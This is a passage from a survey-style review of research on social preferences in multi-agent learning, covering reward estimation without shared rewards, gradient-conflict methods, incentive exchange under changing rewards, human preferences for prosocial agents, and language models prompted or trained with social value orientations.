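LASE needs no access to other agents' rewards because each agent considers only how the others' actions affect its own reward. An agent that weighs others' welfare needs some measure of it, and most methods give it the others' rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes this access. During training, each agent sees the others' observations and actions but only its own reward. It learns to predict that reward from its own experience, then uses the same predictor to estimate what it would have earned in the others' situations.

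The researchers used these estimates in three familiar preferences: social value orientation, inequity aversion, and simple benevolence, which adds a multiple of the others' average outcome. They tried using the estimates in the agent's reward and in the policy update, where an action becomes more likely if the others' prospects turned out better than expected when the agent took it.

An optional look-ahead also counts the reward another agent can expect to receive. Without it, an agent that has just cleaned the river appears to have little reward, even though apples are about to grow for it.

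For each preference, the table shows results from whichever placement of the estimates did better, averaged over eight runs. Escape Room and Cleanup had five agents, and Harvest had seven. The best possible total in Escape Room is 17. "Poorest" is the return of the agent that earned least.

| Learner | Escape Room: total | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: poorest | Harvest: total | Harvest: poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
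| Selfish | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the update | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates in the reward, with look-ahead | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

Agents can learn to cooperate without seeing each other's rewards. In Cleanup, the inequity-averse agents that estimated each other's rewards divided the work and the apples almost evenly. The benevolent agents, which saw the true rewards, split into eaters and cleaners, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning.

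The gains in fairness come from the look-ahead and from where the estimates enter learning, so they do not show that estimates are better than true rewards. The true rewards always entered through the agent's reward and without the look-ahead. When the researchers used benevolent estimates in the same way, the Cleanup total was 1,512 and the poorest agent again got nothing. Inequity-averse agents with estimates but no look-ahead produced only about half as much as those with the look-ahead, and less than those with true rewards.

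Social value orientation's performance fell more when estimates replaced true rewards. In Harvest, its total was 744 with true rewards and at most 280 with estimates. In Escape Room, it was 14.9 with true rewards and about half of the maximum with estimates. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the lower Escape Room total partly to tuning, which had selected a weak weight because it was enough in the trial runs.

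In Harvest, the poorest agent's return was higher (31) in a control that only rescaled each agent's own reward, using no information about others, than with any of the social learners. A high return for the poorest agent therefore does not by itself show that agents take others' rewards into account.

Mohamed and colleagues also tested agents whose view was limited to 15 by 15 cells. Benevolent agents that used reward estimates in the update still cooperated, but inequity aversion with the look-ahead collapsed. The reward estimates were as accurate as before. The look-ahead caused the failure because an agent was now valuing positions from views of parts of the map it might never have seen.

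The method also assumes that an event is worth the same to every agent. When two of the five Cleanup agents valued an apple at 2 points instead of 1, agents that estimated each other's rewards still cooperated, and their totals were similar to those of agents given the true rewards. No group adjusted for the difference, for example by giving more apples to the agents that valued them less.

The balance can also depend on the past. In Escape Room, the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a running record of everyone's estimated returns and reduced the value of an agent's own gains whenever that agent had been ahead. The agents then shared the job of pulling the lever. Their total return fell from 17 to 13.1, but the poorest agent's average rose from −1 to 1.27.

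### Gradients for one's own return and the group's

Kim and Sycara also let the balance depend on who is ahead, but their method, FCGrad, works on the policy update. Each agent computes two gradients. One points towards a higher return for itself (g_own) and the other towards a higher average return for the group (g_all). If the two gradients do not conflict, the agent follows a weighted sum, (1 − β) · g_own + β · g_all. If they conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, it does the following:

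- If the agent earns no more than the average, it follows g_own after removing the part that would lower the group's return.
- If it earns more than the average, it follows g_all after removing the part that would lower its own return.

For example, suppose two agents both have g_own = (1, 0) and g_all = (−1, 2), so the dot product is −1. The agent that is behind adds 0.2 times g_all to g_own and moves along (0.8, 0.4). For a small step, this raises its own return and leaves the group's unchanged. The agent that is ahead gives both gradients equal weight and moves along (0, 2), which for a small step raises the group's return and leaves its own unchanged.

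β is still a constant that the designers chose for each game: 0.5 in Coins, 0.7 in Cleanup and 0.8 in Harvest. As orientations towards the average of the others, these are about 18°, 48° and 56°. Kim and Sycara made all three games unequal. In Coins, 15 of every 16 coins had the green agent's colour, and in the other two games, some of the four agents started closer to the apples.

The table shows equality in extrinsic reward only, calculated as 1 minus the published Gini coefficient, from four training runs. "Fixed mixture" agents always use the weighted sum, with the same β as FCGrad. PCGrad, a method from multi-task learning, removes the conflicting part from both gradients and then averages them. Altruistic Gradient Adjustment uses second derivatives, which take more computation, to steer agents towards stable points of the group's return.

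| Learner | Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own return only | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Group's return only | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Fixed mixture | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| PCGrad | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Altruistic Gradient Adjustment | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| FCGrad | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

In Cleanup, FCGrad's average return was comparable to that of agents trained only on the group's return, and the poorest agent did better than under any other method. Yet the fixed mixture alone achieved most of the equality in Coins and Cleanup, and handling conflicts separately added only 0.04 to 0.05 in each game. A well-chosen constant also accounted for much of the improvement in the traffic experiments with COIN.

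Kim and Sycara prove that a small enough step by one agent never lowers its own return or the group's, provided the other agents' policies stay fixed. When all agents learn at once, another agent's step can lower this agent's return. They also prove that the gap between the agent's return and the group's shrinks to zero if conflicts keep recurring, though they acknowledge that this assumption may fail in practice. FCGrad also requires the agents to share their rewards, so it would not work under the restriction that Mohamed and colleagues impose.

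### Rewards that change during training

The size of players' rewards may change, because demand rises or a sensor wears out, even if their interests stay the same. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can break methods whose incentives have a fixed size. Its prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the one used to test LIO: each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner gets −3. In an earlier method, MATE, cooperating agents exchange tokens worth a fixed amount of reward. To guarantee cooperation in this game, a token must be worth at least 1 point, or at least 10 if all the payoffs grow tenfold.

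Altmann and colleagues' method, DRIVE, uses differences between rewards instead. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus the reward it was sent. DRIVE then adds the lowest reply an agent receives to that agent's reward and subtracts the lowest reply it sends.

Suppose one player keeps defecting against a cooperator. The defector sends 0 and the cooperator replies with −3 − 0 = −3, which swaps their payoffs, so the defector now gets −3 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the other player does. With one neighbour, the defector's effective reward is the neighbour's average, which is an orientation of 90° for that step. Multiplying all payoffs by ten also multiplies the transfer by ten.

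Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times in the prisoner's dilemma, in Coins with two and four players, and in Harvest with twelve. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in the larger games. The researchers then made rewards grow steadily to five times their original size, decay to about 2% of it, jump in steps, or swing up and down. DRIVE kept its level of cooperation in all but the last case, where cooperation dipped when rewards came close to zero and then recovered. MATE maintained cooperation only under steady growth in Harvest, and LIO did so only in four-player Coins.

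### Partners that only seem to help

If reward depends on being helpful, a partner may gain by appearing more helpful than it is. LASE is partly protected against this because it judges each step separately. A partner cannot build up trust and exploit it later, and a misplaced gift gives away at most 1/(N − 1) of one step's reward.

Because LASE gives larger gifts for cooperation it didn't expect, a partner can gain by cooperating less reliably. In Kong and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the selfish learner that cooperated 83% of the time averaged zero points. If it took into account that its reliability reduced the gifts it received, it would do best by cooperating only 42% of the time. Its average would then rise to 0.21 points, and the LASE agent's would fall from 0.83 to 0.21.

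A partner might also perform actions that look useful but achieve nothing. LIO's harvester eventually rewarded a scripted partner whose cleaning shots missed the waste. LASE could make the same mistake if its value network had learned to associate such actions with later apples. As long as the agent keeps learning from its own reward, useless actions should lose their estimated value, but an agent that had stopped learning would keep rewarding them. None of Kong and colleagues' scripted partners pretended to help, so their results don't show how quickly LASE would detect one that did.

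Methods that rely on messages are easier to cheat. Altmann and colleagues analyze rule-breaking in DRIVE, though they don't train agents to deceive. A defector that doesn't send its reward receives no reply, so it keeps the full payoff of 0 and leaves the cooperator with −3. False replies can also penalize players that have done nothing wrong.

A player can even follow DRIVE's rules and benefit from a good record, because a single defection after a long period of cooperation goes almost unpunished. The partner's average is still about −1, so the reply is −1 and the defector ends up with −1, the same as if it had cooperated. The partner is worse off, with −2 instead of −1.

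## Agents of varied orientation with people and in language models

In the experiments so far, the agents' partners were all programs. An agent in everyday use would also meet people, who have their own orientations and can often refuse to deal with it. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had people play with agents at 0° and 45° and recorded which agents they preferred. Other researchers have since given orientations to language models, usually by describing the orientation in a prompt.

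### People playing Coins

In Coins, a player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the partner loses 2 if the coin is of the partner's colour. The extended version of the paper, *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), gives each agent's reward as the weighted sum of its own and its partner's points. Taking a partner's coin is then worth cos θ − 2 · sin θ, which is negative above about 27°. Agents at 45°, 60° or 75° should therefore leave their partner's coins alone.

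The agents trained only with copies of themselves. The selfish ones learned to take coins of both colours. Taking a coin of one's own colour adds 1 to the pair's total and taking one of the other colour subtracts 1, so the selfish agents' collective return stayed near zero. The agents at 45° learned more slowly and took fewer coins, but they learned to avoid their partner's coins, and their collective return rose.

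McKee, Bai and Fiske tested each orientation in a steady version and a "trembling" one, which replaced half of its actions with random ones. They recruited 501 people online and paid them for their points. In the first two studies, each person played 12 one-minute rounds, three with each agent. After every round they rated the agent's warmth and competence, and after every second round they compared the last two agents. In the third study, each person played one round with a single agent, then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone.

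| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 101 | 99 | 301 |
| Average warmth rating, agents at 45° | 2.52 | 2.48 | 2.14 |
| Average warmth rating, agents at 0° | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Fit of preferences predicted from people's scores (R²) | 0.363 | 0.214 | 0.101 |
| Fit of preferences predicted from warmth and competence (R²) | 0.436 | 0.499 | 0.243 |

The ratings had five levels, apparently coded from 0 to 4. The third study uses a different kind of R², so its values can't be compared with the others.

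People preferred the agents at 45° to the selfish ones. Of the two selfish agents, they preferred the trembling one, probably because its random moves made it take fewer of their coins. The published tables do not list people's average score with each agent, but people tended to prefer agents they had scored more with. In the first study, each extra point raised the odds of preferring an agent by 12%.

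Perceived warmth predicted preferences better than score did in all three studies. McKee, Bai and Fiske also found that higher perceived competence was associated with a slightly lower preference for an agent in the first two studies, even after controlling for warmth and score. They had not expected this and do not settle on an explanation.

These results do not show that people would give up money for a warmer partner. The screen displayed only the last three coins taken and no running total, so people had to guess how much they were earning with each agent. Their warmth ratings may partly have reflected that guess.

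The second study gives better evidence that money was not the only reason. To avoid losses, McKee, Bai and Fiske added 2 points to both players' rewards for every coin. They say that this preserves the dilemma, but it also makes it milder. Taking a partner's coin now raises the pair's total by 3 instead of lowering it by 1. Leaving the coin is better for the pair only if the partner collects it, which raises the total by 5. People still preferred the agents at 45°, even though a selfish agent could no longer take points away from anyone.

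The third study used the same payoffs. A one-point difference in perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds that a person would play with the agent again. On average, people rated the agents at 45° as 1.35 points warmer than the selfish ones, which corresponds to odds about 2.7 times as high.

An agent at 45° has no reason to retaliate by taking a partner's coins, so people could exploit it. Some participants admitted exploiting it because it was easy, and several reported feeling guilty. One person who felt guilty tried to take fewer points from the agent afterwards. People reported feeling angry and frustrated with selfish agents.

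The agents had never played with a human in training, so this directly tests them with unfamiliar partners. But it covers only two orientations and one partner at a time, so it cannot show how people would fare in a group of agents with varied orientations.

### The orientations that people have

Psychologists measure a person's orientation with choices about dividing points. In the Slider Measure, a person chooses among nine ways to split points with someone else, in six different sets of options. If s is the average number of points they keep and o the average they give, their orientation is

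arctan((o − 50) / (s − 50))

People with an orientation angle above 57.15° count as altruists, those between 22.45° and 57.15° as prosocial, those between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualists, and those below −12.04° as competitive.

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) use this measure from their earlier experiment, which had samples of 164 and 162 people for two versions of a game. After rounding to whole degrees, only 8° (9%), 35° (15%) and 37° (14%) each accounted for more than 5% of people. This one sample may not represent people in general, but it looks more like two clusters than a single bell curve.

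The most successful Cleanup populations of McKee and colleagues had a mean of 75°, and more than nine in ten of their agents would count as altruists on the measure. However, a measured angle is not the same as the θ in an agent's reward. By our calculation from the published options, someone who always maximized the weighted sum would score 8° with a θ anywhere from just above 0° to about 20°, and 37° with a θ between about 27° and 43°.

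Someone who always chose the most equal split would also score 37°, and could score 35° by slightly favouring themselves in one of the six sets. The upper cluster could therefore contain both people who care about the total, as in the weighted sum, and people who want an even division, as in the target-angle formula at 45°.

The number of partners also affects the comparison. The measure involves only one other person, and a θ between 27° and 43° means giving that person between 51% and 93% of the weight one gives oneself. Someone who gave that same weight to each of four partners would have an orientation between 64° and 75° towards the partners' average. These people may therefore be closer to the successful simulated agents than they appear from the angles alone, though nobody in this sample had to divide points among several others.

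### A Martian colony run by one language model

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) gave orientations to language-model players in Port of Mars, a game about a shared settlement. Five players try to earn points by completing personal projects. The settlement's health starts at 100 and drops by 25 each round, and everyone loses if it falls to zero. Each player has 10 units of time per round to spend on projects or on restoring the settlement's health, and each unit restores one point of health. The players must therefore contribute an average of 5 units each per round to offset the regular loss, and random events can do further damage.

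Gemini 1.5 Flash played all five roles over nine rounds. The prompts explained social value orientation and assigned the players angles of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° and 60°. The player at −15° contributed about 3 units per round and averaged 10 points, while the player at 60° contributed about 7 and averaged 4. Players could also claim "dirty cards", which gave them points but damaged the settlement. The player at −15° claimed 60% of those available to it and the player at 60° claimed 20%, though the rate fell unevenly between those angles.

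The settlement survived in 81% of games. When it collapsed, the players at high angles had usually contributed less than normal, so the group depended on them, even though they earned the least. As in the groups with unequal altruism weights, those who cared most about the others gave up some of their own reward so the group could succeed.

Slumbers and colleagues also tried a group at −30°, −15°, 0°, 15° and 60°. It contributed less to the settlement, had less equal scores and often had lower average points, because a collapse reduces everyone's points to zero. This group differs from the first only in having a player at −30° instead of one at 30°. That lowers the mean from 18° to 6° and increases the spread, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two changes. No group had the same angle for every player, so the experiment also doesn't show whether mixed groups do better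 than uniform ones.

When the players could not hold a meeting each round, survival fell from 81% to 71%. Slumbers and colleagues then made one player the leader. Survival was lower when the leader had a higher angle, perhaps because a leader at 60° was already contributing nearly as much as it could. A leader at −15° urged the others to put the settlement first and then planned to contribute almost nothing itself.

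Having a leader did not clearly help. From the published percentages, the average survival rate works out to about 83% when everyone knew who the leader was, hardly more than without a leader. It was about 67% both when only the leader knew and when everyone except the leader knew.

A single request to the model produced the whole discussion, so the meetings were not really conversations between separate agents. The prompt also described every player's orientation. Other people's orientations are normally hidden, and hiding them was central to Baker's experiments.

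In another test, Slumbers and colleagues prompted the model with four cultural outlooks instead of angles and compared it with human players. The four types ranked in the same order in the model as among people in their use of dirty cards. But the model's average contributions ranged from 13 to 34 units depending on the type, whereas all four types of people contributed between 47 and 53. The prompts appear to have exaggerated the differences between types, so the steep effect of the angles may also be exaggerated.

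### Language models given people's measured orientations

Saponara and colleagues had human data for the same game their models played, so they could compare the models with people more closely. In their Centipede Game, two players take turns deciding whether to stop or pass. The player who stops gets 75% of a shared pot and the other gets 25%. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with every pass. If the players pass on all six turns, they get nothing in the "zero-end" version and equal shares in the "fair-end" version. A selfish player who expects a selfish partner should stop at once in either version.

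An altruism weight could keep the game going. Stopping on the first turn gives 30 points to oneself and 10 to the partner. Passing gives 20 to oneself and 60 to the partner if the partner stops on the second turn. In that case, passing has the higher weighted sum when tan θ exceeds 0.2, or θ exceeds about 11°. The same calculation gives thresholds of 23°, 29°, 32° and 35° for the next four turns, so passing requires a stronger altruistic orientation as the pot grows.

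Saponara and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B, and the 9B and 27B versions of Qwen3.5. They switched off reasoning and read each model's probabilities for its first word. For the conditioned version, they used the 56 different sets of choices that people had made in the Slider Measure. They gave the model one set at a time, with its angle and category, and told it to act accordingly. They then averaged the results, weighting each set by how many people had made those choices.

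They measured fit by mean absolute error, the average gap between a model's probability of stopping on each turn and the human probability. The table shows averages over the eight models.

| Version of the game | Error without an orientation | Error with people's orientations | Average reduction for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-end | 0.32 | 0.24 | 25% |
| Fair-end | 0.46 | 0.28 | 36% |

The lowest error was about 0.1 in each version, from Qwen3.5-27B in the zero-end game and GPT-5.4 Mini in the fair-end game. The models were generally less likely to stop at higher angles and more likely to stop on most later turns, as the thresholds above would suggest. On the last turn of the zero-end game, however, higher angles made stopping slightly more likely, which makes sense for an altruist because passing would leave both players with nothing.

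The improvement looks less impressive next to a player that stops with probability 0.5 on every turn. Only two of the eight conditioned models came closer to people than this player did in the zero-end game, and five did in the fair-end game. Most models without an orientation chose almost deterministically on many turns. Averaging over different prompts can move such extreme probabilities toward 0.5, which may explain some of the better fit. The measure also compares whole populations, so a model could score well while predicting the wrong choices for particular people.

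A good fit doesn't require a model to understand the game either. GPT-5.4 Mini had the best fit in the fair-end game but passed the experiment's comprehension test less than 23% of the time.

Saponara and colleagues also gave the models the Slider Measure without assigning them an orientation. The average angles all fell between 8° and 37°, but they depended on the wording. GPT-5.4 scored as selfish when asked for its own choice but as prosocial when asked to predict a participant's choice. Reversing the order of the options lowered the measured angle for most models but raised it for GPT-5.4. A model's measured angle also did not predict how it played the Centipede Game. The researchers conclude that the models can translate a described orientation into choices without having a stable one of their own.

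Other studies also find that the default depends on the model and the task. In the simulated social dilemma in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), one type of model starts out self-interested and becomes more prosocial as norms develop, while another pursues the total benefit from the start. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a model with no assigned character gave another player 46.4% of its endowment on average.

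No single altruism weight would produce this last result in a one-for-one split, because an agent maximizing the weighted sum keeps everything if its angle is below 45° and gives everything away if it is above. A preference for nearly equal shares fits better, and a 46.4% gift would correspond to a target angle of about 41°.

### What a prompt cannot show about learned weights

An agent trained with an altruism weight has to discover which actions its angle favours. A prompted model relies instead on what it has learned from text about competitive or altruistic people, and in Port of Mars the prompt listed the category for each range of angles. In one explanation, the model first classified −15° as competitive and then reasoned from that label. The angle may therefore affect the model's behaviour mainly through the category it falls into.

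Prompting can show how a group might behave if its members acted on given orientations, provided the model represents those orientations accurately. It cannot show which weights would emerge under selection or a meta-gradient, because a player assigned an orientation of 60° keeps it however little it earns. It also doesn't reveal problems that arise during training, such as credit assignment under a team reward or uniform altruists splitting into givers and takers.

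A researcher could train a language model on the weighted sum of rewards, state the angle that sets the weights in the prompt, and draw a new angle for each episode, as Baker did with small networks. Testing the model at angles not used in training would show whether it had learned what the number means or only how to act out a few categories.

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* offers another way to go beyond prompts. The researchers gave a model prompts that differed only in whether its character was generous or selfish, looked for internal features that differed between the two, and tested whether those features affected its choices. The same method could help show whether a model trained with an altruism weight represents other people's payoffs differently from one that has only been told to be generous.

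### Altruism weights in the training of language models

Some recent studies do train language models, with objectives that resemble altruism weights. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses the *homo moralis* preferences described earlier, which put some weight on what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The experimenters calculated the best choices for a self-interested player and a moral one in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of those choices rather than with rewards. They fixed the moral weight in advance.

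*MoralReason* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, but rewards a model for agreeing with a moral theory in written dilemmas. Training towards duty-based ethics raised the model's agreement score on unfamiliar types of dilemma by 0.450, to 0.657. This is evidence that a trained preference can carry over to new cases, though the reward did not depend on what anyone else earned.

*GTAlign* (2025) comes closer to an altruism weight. It scores an assistant's answer for the user's welfare and for the model's own "welfare" as its designers define it. They trained with either score alone, with a weighted sum of the two, and with a Cobb-Douglas reward, which multiplies powers of the two scores:

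reward = Uᵃ · Lᵇ

In the Cobb-Douglas reward, U is the user's score, L is the model's, and a and b are constants. A small gain for the user counts (a · L) / (b · U) times as much as an equal gain for the model. This ratio rises as the user's score falls, so the effective weight on altruism changes even though the constants do not. The Cobb-Douglas reward gave the highest combined welfare of the four, with an average improvement of 7.2% across tasks.

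*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in games between language models as in small networks. The models were inclined to cooperate before training, but standard reinforcement learning made them opportunistic, and they learned to exploit even advanced models. A cooperative default may therefore not survive training on a model's own reward.

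Piche and colleagues restored cooperation with Advantage Alignment, which accounts for how an agent's behaviour affects what its opponents learn. In three two-player dilemmas, including one that required negotiation in ordinary language, the resulting models earned higher collective payoffs and resisted exploitation by greedy opponents. An agent that simply valued its partner's reward, like those at 45° in Coins, would not have resisted this exploitation.

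None of these four studies draws the weight on another party's payoff from a distribution or lets the model learn it.
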